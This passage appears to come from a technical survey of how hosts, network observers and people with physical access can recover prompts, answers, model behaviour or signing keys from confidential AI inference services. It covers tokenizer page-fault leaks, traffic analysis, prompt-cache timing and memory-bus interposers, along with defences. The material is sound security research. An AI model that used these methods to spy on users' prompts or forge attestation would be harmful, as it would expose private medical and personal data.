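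The attacker must first find where the vocabulary is stored in the VM's memory by sending prompts that repeat a single token and watching which pages respond. For Llama 3.2, this took about 4,000 prompts and six hours. The resulting map works for every user until the program restarts.

Hornetz and colleagues then observed 500 questions, each processed only once, and used another language model to clean up the results. The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, and they recovered more than half of the questions perfectly. In a separate test on 500 invented personal profiles, they recovered the US Social Security number in 90.8% of cases with Llama and 99.8% with Gemma. Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 or 346 milliseconds on average, so a user would hardly notice.

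The test conditions favoured the attacker, since the VM had one CPU core and ran a small model with llama.cpp. A busy service that tokenizes several prompts at once would probably produce a more confusing trace, and the attacker would have to prepare again for a different tokenizer. However, the attacker needs only an account with the service and the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, and does not need the weights. Hornetz and colleagues argue that moving the model to a GPU should not prevent the attack, because tokenization normally stays on the CPU, but they ran their own tests entirely on the CPU.

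Similar leaks exist on computers without a TEE. Adiletta and Sunar's *Spill The Beans* (2025) describes a program that recovered 80% to 90% of a secret API key, and about 40% of English text, by watching the cache once. Gao and colleagues' *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack that exploits the table from which a model fetches the numbers for each token. These leaks come from the serving software's memory access pattern, which does not change when the software runs in a TEE.

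### Recovering tokens from the model's neurons

A host can also observe some of the model's computation if the serving software skips unnecessary work. A language model's layers contain thousands of simple units called neurons, many of which output zero for a given token. Some serving programs save time by not reading the weights that would multiply those zeros, so which weights they read depends on the token.

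Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) used this pattern in *SparSEEty* to recover both prompts and answers from a TDX VM running PowerInfer. The host supplies the VM's disk, which let them see when the VM loaded each part of the model file and work out where in memory the weights went. In most of the models they tested, one neuron's outgoing weights take up 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or two whole pages, so a page fault shows that a particular neuron was active.

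The researchers monitored only the 100 most informative neurons in the first layer. To reconstruct the text, they ran their own copy of the model, ranked the possible next tokens by likelihood and chose the first token that would produce the observed pattern. When too few neurons are monitored, the errors tend to be plausible words. With 40 neurons in one model, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001".

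With 100 neurons monitored, the reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in which 1 is a perfect match, for all five models and all five text collections. Monitoring slowed the service by 3.7% to 7.2%, which an operator could easily pass off as normal variation. The attacker needs the base model's weights but no account. Adding a private adapter to the base model did not prevent the attack, although one model then scored only 0.91 even with 400 neurons monitored.

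This attack applies to fewer services than the one on tokenizers, because it works only when a processor does at least part of the model's calculations and skips inactive neurons. Two of the five models had too few inactive neurons, so the researchers made the software discard the weakest half of the activations.

Jo and colleagues also considered a service that keeps the busiest half of the neurons on a GPU, hidden from the host. Three models still leaked everything through the remaining half, a fourth scored 0.90, and the fifth leaked almost nothing. They suggest running the whole model on the GPU as a possible defence. Mixture-of-experts models also read different weights for different tokens, so a service that keeps some experts in the processor's memory might leak in a similar way, but the researchers did not test this.

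### Single-stepping and attacks on keys

Single-stepping gives a much more detailed view of a program than page faults do. Intel designed TDX to resist it. If the host appears to interrupt the VM too quickly, the TDX Module lets the VM run a random number of instructions before returning control to the host. In TDXdown (2024), Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth slowed the processor's clock so that the module's timing check no longer detected the single-stepping. Intel replaced that check with one that counts instructions.

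Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues got around the new check in *TDXploit* (2025). According to Hornetz and colleagues, the random numbers came from a state shared by all the TDX VMs on a core, so an attacker could learn the sequence from their own VMs and predict how far the victim would run. Each step takes 3.7 milliseconds, so a billion instructions, which a processor normally finishes in about a second or less, would take 43 days. The method therefore suits short cryptographic routines much better than a language model. Intel had announced plans for a fix when Hornetz and colleagues wrote, but it is unclear whether the fix has been released.

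*TDXploit* reports attacks on cryptographic keys and one-time-password secrets, not on prompts. Hornetz and colleagues also recovered part of an AES key, but from an old implementation that OpenSSL disables by default because of this weakness. These results show how precisely a host can observe a VM, but they matter to the doctor only indirectly. A host that stole the private key behind the doctor's encrypted connection could impersonate the VM and receive later prompts.

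### False interrupts and altered memory

Other attacks change what the VM does. CacheWarp, published by Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues in 2023, exploited the delay before data in the processor's cache reaches main memory. On AMD processors, the host could run an instruction that discarded the cached data, so the VM continued with an older value. By discarding specific writes, the researchers logged in without a password and recovered an RSA key. AMD issued a microcode patch (an update to the processor's internal instructions) for its third-generation EPYC chips.

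Heckler (2024), by Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, affected both SEV-SNP and TDX. The host injected an interrupt that Linux normally treats as a request from a program. Handling the request overwrites a register, so an interrupt sent just after a password check could make a failed check count as a success. Linux developers fixed this in the kernel.

An intruder who logs in to the VM can read prompts directly, which makes these attacks more powerful than a side channel. But the demonstrations relied on a login program, so the same method would not work on an image without one, such as the hospital's. Schlüter and Shinde's RMPocalypse (2025) targeted AMD's page-ownership table, which sits below the operating system. The host could overwrite entries while the Secure Processor was still setting up the table, which undermined the checks that depend on it. AMD has issued firmware fixes.

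New features also add code that may contain such flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a review by Google, reports that Intel added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX Module between versions 1.0 and 1.5, partly to let operators move running VMs between servers.

### What HyperTheft recovered

In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used repeated ciphertext to imitate neural networks running under AMD's SEV. The attack generates different weights that perform roughly the same task as the original model's, although people often describe it as stealing the model's weights.

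The attack relies on deterministic encryption. A neural network often writes the same value to an address twice in a row, partly because a common operation turns every negative number into zero. For each address, the attacker records a 1 when a write leaves the ciphertext unchanged and a 0 when it changes. The joined records form a trace of one run of the model.

A trace contains far too little information to determine every weight. But many different sets of weights can perform the same task, so the researchers trained a second network to produce one such set from a trace. They collected images of the same general kind as the victim's, such as photographs, and trained small models to tell pairs of classes apart. The second network learned to compress each model's trace to 64 numbers and expand those into weights for a substitute model. The attacker can then use this network on a trace from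 an unknown victim.

The attacker has to know the type of input and whether the model sorts items into classes or predicts a number. They do not need to know the model's structure, send it queries or have examples of the classes it recognises. One run of the victim model is enough if it has two classes, but with ten classes the attacker needs at least ten runs and builds a substitute for each class.

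| Victim | Task | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet and ResNet | Chest X-rays, two classes | 90% to 95% | 83% to 89% |
| LeNet and ResNet | CIFAR10 photographs, two classes | 90% to 95% | 77% to 83% |
| ViT, attention layers only | Handwritten digits, two classes | 94% to 98% | 91% to 97% |
| ResNet | ImageNet photographs, ten classes | 90% to 95% | 68% to 73% |
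| ResNet, with 21 substitutes voting | ImageNet photographs, ten classes | 90% to 95% | 91% to 94% |

Guessing would give 50% with two classes and 10% with ten, so the substitutes reproduce much of the victims' behavior. For the chest X-ray models, an attacker using the substitutes could also tell correctly about 60% of the time whether an image had been used in training, compared with 50% by guessing.

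The researchers simulated the traces of individual writes for every model except ViT, because the tool for recording them did not work with the firmware they needed. They report that simulated and real traces matched on programs where both worked. For ViT, they used a real but coarser tool and recovered only the attention layers, assuming that the rest of the model was public.

None of the models attacked in HyperTheft was a language model. A large language model has billions of weights and does far more than sort images into ten classes, so the paper is weak evidence that a host could copy one.

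Related attacks recover a model's inputs. *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed images and videos from repeated ciphertext, with a success rate above 90% in half of the more than 100 settings. This attack would seriously threaten a hospital that analysed scans on an exposed processor. Yan and colleagues, cited by Jo and colleagues, inferred partial information about a prompt by comparing ciphertext and moving the VM's pages.

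### Whether ciphertext hiding or a GPU stops it

Ciphertext hiding, where enabled, should stop the software version of HyperTheft because the host can no longer read the ciphertext it needs to compare. TDX's block on such reads should do the same. Neither defence prevents page-fault or cache attacks, so TDX remained vulnerable to the attacks on prompts.

Running the whole model on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode should also stop HyperTheft, because the network's intermediate results stay in GPU memory that the host cannot read and the encrypted link does not repeat ciphertext. This follows from how the mode works, but Yuan and colleagues did not test it. The same reasoning suggests that the GPU would hide the neuron patterns that SparSEEty exploits, since the host cannot block pages in the GPU's protected memory.

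Little research has tested whether the GPU has side channels of its own. Gu and colleagues' experiments on the H100 exposed timing and command labels but no prompts. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most private data is on the GPU during serving, but excludes side channels from its own design's threat model. Forough and colleagues list leakage during token-by-token generation as an open research problem. The lack of a public attack is therefore only moderately reassuring.

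Attacks on weights have also exploited weaknesses that a fully protected GPU service would not have. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from SGX enclaves by observing which memory a network's activation functions use. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) targets systems that keep most of a model outside the TEE in disguised form. It exploits a flaw in how those systems reuse random values, not a side channel, and recovers the secrets of one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes.

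### Why chip makers leave this to developers

Intel and AMD do not treat the attack on tokenizers as a flaw in their processors. In its security notice *TDXRay* (2026), Intel calls it an "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and says that software inside the TEE can prevent it. In its own *TDXRay* (2026), AMD places the techniques outside the SEV-SNP threat model and recommends constant-time code, which performs the same steps and uses the same memory addresses regardless of the secret.

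This position has practical reasons. A cloud host needs to move memory and share processors. The hardware cannot identify which of a program's memory accesses depend on a secret, but developers can, and those who write cryptographic libraries have learned to avoid such accesses.

The advice is much harder to follow for a language-model service. Shi and colleagues count 146,000 lines of code in the serving program vLLM and 2.4 million in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Customers are also unlikely to realise that a host can read prompts from the tokenizer even when its processor is fully patched and passes every attestation check. Intel and AMD can reasonably ask developers to fix their code, but providers should then tell customers whether they have done so.

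### What can reduce the risk

The tokenizer is relatively easy to protect. Hornetz and colleagues replaced its table with an oblivious one, so an observer cannot tell lookups apart by their access patterns. On a desktop processor, lookups became 53 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token, far less than the time a model needs to answer. *OTRO* (2026) also proposes oblivious memory for tokenizers. Shi and colleagues' system tokenizes the prompt on the user's device, so the server never looks up the words.

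Hornetz and colleagues notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. It is unclear which of them have changed their tokenizers. Meta had already left a similar warning from the Trail of Bits audit unresolved.

Against SparSEEty, a provider can switch off the shortcut that skips inactive neurons, though this can reduce speed by up to half. The provider could also shuffle the weights within an encrypted model file so that the host does not know which page belongs to which neuron. However, an attacker with an account could eventually learn the new layout by sending chosen prompts.

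Renting a whole machine keeps other customers away from the shared cache, but it does not restrict the operator, who still controls the host. Apple's rules for its servers at Google also cover the host and are meant to close that gap. A VM can also monitor for unusual numbers of page faults. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that future chips let a VM prevent changes to its memory map, which would stop the host from blocking pages.

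Every attack in the table requires control of the host. Patches work best against attacks that exploit a mistake, and a client can enforce them by rejecting old firmware. They help less when an attack uses a capability that the chip maker meant the host to have.

| Attack | Target | What else the attacker needs | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | SEV-SNP | Nothing | Login without a password; RSA key | AMD microcode patch |
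| Heckler | SEV-SNP and TDX | Nothing | Login without a password | Linux update |
| RMPocalypse | SEV-SNP | Nothing | Control over page ownership | AMD firmware update |
| TDXdown | TDX | Nothing | Single-stepping | New check in the TDX Module |
| *TDXploit* | TDX | VMs on the same core | Single-stepping; cryptographic secrets | Planned by Intel; status unclear |
| HyperTheft | SEV | Readable ciphertext and similar data | Substitutes for small models | Ciphertext hiding |
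| TDXRay | TDX | An account and the vocabulary | Prompts | Oblivious tokenizer; Intel's notice offers no chip patch |
| SparSEEty | TDX | The base model's weights | Prompts and answers | Changes to the serving software |

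## What do encrypted traffic and response times reveal?

Encrypted traffic can reveal what a conversation is about, and sometimes much of its wording, because encryption leaves the size, number and timing of messages visible. A customer can also learn from response times that another customer has recently sent the same opening text, if the two share a cache. A TEE alone does not stop either leak, although nobody appears to have publicly tested these attacks on a confidential service.

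### How packet sizes give away word lengths

Memory encryption protects an answer only while it is on the server. To reach the user, the answer has to leave the confidential VM as TLS packets, which the host passes to the network. TLS hides the contents but barely changes the size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Encryption adds only a small constant to the length of the text in each packet, so the cloud operator, a gateway, an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi can measure how much text each packet carries. Most assistants also stream their answers, sending tokens as the model produces them, so an observer gets many small measurements instead of one total.

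Suppose the doctor asks an assistant to draft a message for a patient, and the draft begins "I have an itchy rash". A token usually includes the space before its word. If the service sends one token per packet and each packet carries 100 bytes of other data, an observer sees the sizes in the last row:

| Token | I | have | an | itchy | rash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with the space | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
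| Packet size in bytes | 101 | 105 | 103 | 106 | 105 |

After subtracting the 100 bytes and the spaces, the observer knows the words have 1, 4, 2, 5 and 4 letters. "I need an extra room" also fits these lengths, so the observer needs context to choose between the candidate sentences.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used language models to reconstruct AI assistants' answers from encrypted traffic. One model predicted the opening sentence from its token lengths, and another predicted each later sentence from its token lengths and the sentence before it. Both learned from sample answers, because assistants tend to repeat stock phrases. An attacker who only watched the network could accurately reconstruct 29% of an assistant's answers and identify the topic of 55%. The method worked on traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

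Those figures no longer apply to the large services, which soon began to hide token lengths. But *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's chatbot still sent each token in its own packet without padding, which exposed the token's length.

### Recognising topics and whole conversations

Whisper Leak recovers only the topic of a conversation, but it also works on some services that put several tokens in each packet. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version to 28 commercial models up to 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers and tested them on wordings held back from training.

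The area under the precision-recall curve measures accuracy here, and it reaches 100% if a classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models, and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what an internet provider or a government could do if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they project that it could find 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is uncertain because they tested it on at most 11,716 unrelated conversations per model. If the real false-alarm rate were one in 10,000, the attacker would flag five unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. But the attack kept improving when they collected more data for one model, so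 a well-funded attacker might do better than the study.

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover both the question and the answer. Their attacker first sends many similar questions to the same application and stores the resulting traffic patterns. When a victim's traffic resembles a stored pattern, a language model drafts a conversation that would produce the same token counts and lengths. The attacker sends the draft question to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's and revises the draft. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. The questions came from structured datasets with ten topics each, which probably made the task easier than with free conversation.

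They also found that an application can undo its provider's protection. GPT-4o's API usually put two tokens in a packet, and a classifier picked the correct medical topic from ten options 73% of the time. A GPT-based chatbot built with a common web framework passed the text on one token at a time, and accuracy rose to 92%. A hospital that builds its own interface could make the same mistake.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026), a larger study, suggests that traffic also reveals which model is answering. The researchers recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server. A classifier used packet sizes, directions and timing to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy and the kind of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7%. When several AI agents worked together, it picked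 the right task out of ten up to 90.7% of the time. However, the attacker knew the possible models, request types and tasks in advance, and the exchanges used only 60 different prompts.

### Leaks from speculative decoding

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. The service can send several tokens together if the large model accepts them, but a step produces only one token if the first proposal is rejected. Predictable text therefore arrives in bigger bursts than unusual text, and the pattern of bursts depends on what the answer contains. Padding every token to the same length does not hide how many tokens arrive at once.

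Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured only the time between packets. On open-source systems, a passive observer could tell medical from coding conversations with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, the observer could only distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language. An attacker who could also control part of the prompt recovered phone and credit card numbers, but only on open-source systems.

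Packet sizes are less sensitive to network delays than timing is. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. On a remote server running vLLM, the attack was right 77.6% of the time when the model chose its words fairly predictably and 24% when its choices were more random, compared with 2% expected from guessing. In a more realistic test, an attacker without the users' exact questions trained on questions about common diseases and identified the disease or symptom in 20% to 40% of cases across the systems tested.

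### What a shared prompt cache reveals

If a prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the service can reuse the KV cache for that part, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. When customers share a cache, this difference in timing leaks information between them. For example, someone with only an ordinary account and a copy of a long report could check whether another customer had recently submitted it by timing the response.

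Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services for prompt caching in September and October 2024. (They are a Stanford group, not the researchers who examined NVIDIA's H100.) The Stanford researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another and measured the wait for the first token. They compared 250 such waits with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a service as caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

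The researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so only for a model that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. Its chat model shared the cache only within each customer's organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, such as ending sharing between organisations.

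The audit did not show that an attacker could read a stranger's prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to extend a guess one token at a time but could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each attempt also cached the attacker's guess, which spoiled later measurements. They consider the attack more plausible when the attacker already knows most of the prompt, such as a standard form with a few personal details.

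A gateway can reintroduce cache sharing between customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no sharing between customers who connected directly. But customers of the gateway OpenRouter shared its account with each provider, so the provider treated them as one organisation. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported cached tokens in every test between two customers, and OpenAI did so in 4.8% of tests. Fireworks does not normally report such counts, but its response times showed clear sharing. The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own credentials for the provider. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report, but it is unclear whether it has since separated its customers' caches.

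### Whether confidential services leak in the same way

All of these results come from ordinary services or research servers. The closest evidence from a confidential service is an unresolved issue in the WhatsApp audit that answer sizes are visible, but the auditors did not report using those sizes to recover a topic or message. Shi and colleagues ran their confidential serving system with speculative decoding but did not study what its traffic reveals.

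The packet attacks very likely also work against confidential services, because a TEE does not change the size of what it sends. The operator could measure packet timing more accurately than an internet provider, since it sees packets before network delays affect them, and it could also use processor-level side channels. An attacker would have to train the attack on traffic from the confidential service, because confidential mode changes the time each step takes.

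Whether the cache attack also works against confidential inference depends on the service. A hospital that rents its own confidential VM doesn't share its cache with other customers, and Apple's rule that its servers keep nothing after a request should also prevent the leak. A confidential service that handles many customers on one server could be vulnerable even if it passes every attestation check. If its code is public, a reviewer can at least see how it divides the cache.

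### What the defences achieve

Several providers fixed the problem described in Whisper Leak before its publication in November 2025: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of text to each streamed message. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, this padding is on by default, but a developer who trusts the network can switch it off to save bandwidth.

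The simplest defence for caches is to give each user a separate one. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the speed benefit, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested cases where users do share openings. Separate caches raised the typical wait for the first token by about 45% with a 14-billion-parameter model. A hospital whose staff all use one long template could reasonably share a cache internally, as long as no other customer can use it.

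Yan and Zhang propose keeping the shared cache and delaying answers only when someone appears to be guessing what it contains. Their system counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, it answers the first without added delay, but a second in quick succession triggers a delay that makes cached and uncached prompts look alike. With this defense, three published attacks did little better than guessing. But the design assumes an honest host. In a confidential service, the host might still see from the GPU's activity when the answer was really ready.

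| Defence | Measured protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Whisper Leak's score for GPT-4o mini fell from 97.5% to 92.9%; Wei and colleagues report a 70% reduction in accuracy | Up to 8.7 times as much data per packet in Wei and colleagues' tests |
| Padding to a fixed size | 98% reduction in accuracy in Wei and colleagues' tests | 230 times as much data per packet |
| Batching several tokens | Whisper Leak's score for GPT-4o mini fell from 98.2% to 94.8%; Wei and colleagues report a reduction of up to 50% | Text appears in larger jumps |
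| Added noise in the form of fake packets | Whisper Leak's score for GPT-4o mini fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |
| Separate cache for each user | Removes the leak between users | About 45% longer wait in one test with shared openings |
| Delays for suspected guessing | Attacks fall almost to guesswork | Slower answers for anyone who triggers it |

These defences worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably makes their attack impractical for now, even though the attack's score remains high.

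In a confidential service, the program inside the TEE has to add the padding before it encrypts the answer, because a server outside the TEE would add it only after the cloud operator had seen the original sizes. When nobody is waiting to read the text, the safest choice is to turn streaming off and pad the whole answer to a standard size. A hospital that prepares discharge letters overnight would lose almost nothing by doing this.

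### What a gateway still sees

A gateway that carries only ciphertext still needs some information to route and bill each request. Its operator can see which account sent the request, from what IP address, at what time and usually for which model. If the operator charges by use, the gateway also needs the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer.

An exact token count can reveal what padding hides. Suppose the hospital uses a model to label scans, and "benign" takes fewer tokens than "suspicious, refer urgently". The internet provider sees only padded packets, but the gateway can infer the result from the billed token count. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work that used the length of an answer to infer its language or the category a model had chosen. The count of cached tokens also reveals that a request repeats earlier text, perhaps because the doctor has returned to the same patient's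 file. A service could limit both leaks by counting tokens inside the TEE and releasing only monthly totals.

OpenRouter's pooled account gives its customers some privacy from the provider, much as anonymous routing does, because the provider sees one organisation instead of each customer. Customers who use their own credentials to avoid sharing a cache lose this privacy, because the provider can link every request to their account.

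## What can someone with physical access to the server do?

Someone who controls a server's software and can open its case can forge the attestation that clients rely on. On a machine with Intel TDX, they can also read a confidential VM's memory in plaintext. Researchers demonstrated these attacks between December 2024 and September 2026, using parts that cost from about $10 to just under $1,000. The attacks target the processor's memory modules, which sit in sockets on the circuit board where an attacker can reach them. None of the attacks reads a GPU's own memory.

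| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | Equipment | Control needed besides physical access | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | SEV-SNP | About $10; sometimes software alone | Server administrator | Minutes | False attestation |
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | Server SGX | Under $1,000 | Operating system | Under 45 minutes | Forged SGX reports |
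| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Server SGX, SEV-SNP | About $50 | Operating system | Unclear | SGX memory read and altered; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Operating system | 3 or 15 minutes, depending on the account | Forged SGX and TDX reports; keys stolen from an AMD VM |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 | Operating system, hypervisor and BIOS | Minutes to install | TDX memory read; forged TDX measurement |

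All of these except BadRAM use an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its socket. A passive interposer records memory traffic, while an active one changes it. As early as 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, watched an enclave's memory traffic to track which addresses it used. But estimates then put the equipment at around $170,000, which made such attacks easy to dismiss.

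### Two addresses for the same memory

In BadRAM, the attacker changes the capacity that a memory module reports to the processor at start-up, so that the module appears larger than it is. The extra addresses map to memory that is already in use, giving that memory a second address. AMD's page-ownership table stops the hypervisor from writing to a VM's page at its proper address, but not at the second one. The hypervisor can use the second address to save the page's ciphertext and restore it later.

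According to CyberInsider, this let the researchers bypass SEV-SNP's attestation, so a customer would not notice an altered VM. Creative Collaboration's *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* (2024) reports that an administrator can sometimes carry out the attack using software alone. Intel's TDX and server SGX resisted it. *Rogue Memory* explains that this is because trusted firmware looks for duplicate addresses at start-up. AMD released firmware that also checks the memory's configuration.

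Battering RAM gets past these checks because its interposer behaves normally during start-up and redirects addresses only afterwards. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. The researchers bypassed attestation on a fully updated AMD machine. On Intel, they could read and change the contents of SGX enclaves in plaintext. Because the enclaves share one encryption key, ciphertext from a victim's enclave decrypts correctly in the attacker's. The attack does not work on DDR5, the newer memory that current servers use.

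### How TEE.fail extracts Intel's signing key

WireTap and TEE.fail observe the memory without changing it. WireTap took a signing key from an SGX machine with DDR4. TEE.fail (Chuang et al.) extended the method to DDR5 and therefore to TDX.

The researchers' interposer could watch only one of the 16 memory channels that Intel requires for TDX, so they worked out how the processor spreads addresses across the modules and altered the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced the data out of the processor's caches, because data doesn't cross the memory bus while it stays in a cache.

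The target was the Provisioning Certification Key, which an SGX enclave holds. Intel certifies one for each machine, and the machine uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. TDX depends on it too, because an SGX enclave also signs TDX reports, as Intel explains in its set-up guide.

The key belongs to a standard signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number k and computes:

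s = (h + r × d) ÷ k mod n

Here d is the private key, h is a hash of the message and n is a fixed public number. The published signature consists of s and r, a number that depends on k. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by n. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to find the private key:

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r mod n

As a toy example, suppose n = 11, d = 5, h = 3, r = 2 and k = 4. The signature is s = 6, because 6 × 4 and 3 + 2 × 5 both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. An attacker who knows k computes 6 × 4 − 3 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 10, and divides by 2 to get the private key, 5.

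The secret k leaks through deterministic encryption. The signing program processes k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a table. Constant-time code hides which entry is selected from an attacker who can see only addresses, but an attacker on the memory bus can also see when a ciphertext repeats. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries, matched the selected entries' ciphertexts against it and recovered k from one signing operation.

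The attacked machine was fully patched and had Intel's best security status, UpToDate. The attack would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit, though accounts of its length differ. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes.

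### Why one key endangers other services

An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report containing any measurement, including that of a service the attacked machine has never run. Chuang and colleagues signed a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification with the status UpToDate.

Suppose the attacker buys a used server, extracts its key and copies the published measurement of the service that the doctor uses. When the doctor's device connects, the attacker uses the extracted key to sign a report that contains the device's nonce, the attacker's own public key and the expected measurement, and that lists debugging as off. Every check on the processor's report succeeds, and the doctor's device encrypts the prompt for an unprotected computer.

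The attacker must also get the connection routed to that computer. A dishonest gateway or provider could easily arrange this, as could anyone who joins a decentralised network that admits every server with a valid report. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain project, and received its shared secret. Chuang and colleagues instead took a Secret key from an enclave's memory. All of the network's validators share one master key, so compromising one machine was enough to expose them all.

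Other attackers may also be able to redirect a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection and found that none prevented a relay to a malicious machine. The affected systems included WhatsApp's Private Processing. *TEE Anchor* argues that if the report includes the server's certificate, the attacker still needs a stolen private key, which a physical attack could provide.

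### A GPU report from another computer

NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the processor's TEE to check the GPU. If the processor's report is false, a genuine GPU report no longer proves anything about where the model is running.

Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, the open-source system behind Phala and NEAR AI. They used a forged TDX report to claim that the VM was running the software that checks its own GPU, and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. An attacker can relay the client's nonce to a real GPU elsewhere, which signs a fresh, valid report. The prompt then goes to the attacker's machine, where the model runs in the clear.

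This attack passed NVIDIA's attestation while two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, ran without any TEE. It requires no flaw in the GPU and no access to its internals. The attacker could rent the genuine GPU from a cloud company.

### What differs on AMD

TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key. According to *TEE Anchor*, SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe the keys being used. On AMD, the Secure Processor signs the attestation reports.

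Chuang and colleagues stole keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor, despite ciphertext hiding. That theft affects only services that use the stolen keys, whereas Intel's key can be used to attest any SGX or TDX program.

This difference doesn't make AMD safer overall. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret seed behind the attestation key of AMD's third-generation EPYC processors (Milan) using only software, so an attacker doesn't need to open the server. The attack uses a flaw in the Secure Processor's firmware decryption to run custom code on it, then reads the seed through weak access controls on the chip's fuses.

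### DDRop makes the processor read old data

The newest attack works because server memory encryption does not check freshness, meaning whether data is the latest version written. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an active interposer that discards chosen writes to memory. The interposer corrupts a command so that the memory module rejects it, then suppresses the warning that should reach the processor. The old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

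On TDX, DDRop attacks the encrypted address map that keeps VMs apart. Intel's TDX Module writes empty entries to each page it adds to the map. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps entries that the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address in the server.

From there, the attacker can corrupt the settings of another VM. The corrupted data decrypts to random bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on debug mode. The host can then copy the VM's memory in plaintext, including any prompt. Afterwards it can restore the original settings, and the victim's attestation shows nothing unusual.

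TDX's optional cryptographic integrity blocks this tampering with other VMs, but it doesn't stop the attacker from changing the recorded measurement of their own VM. Intel's hardware then signs a report that identifies a backdoored program as the trusted one. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system with an interposer. DDRop can also interfere with VMs on AMD, but its public description reports forged attestation only on Intel.

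### The chip makers' position and the researchers' reply

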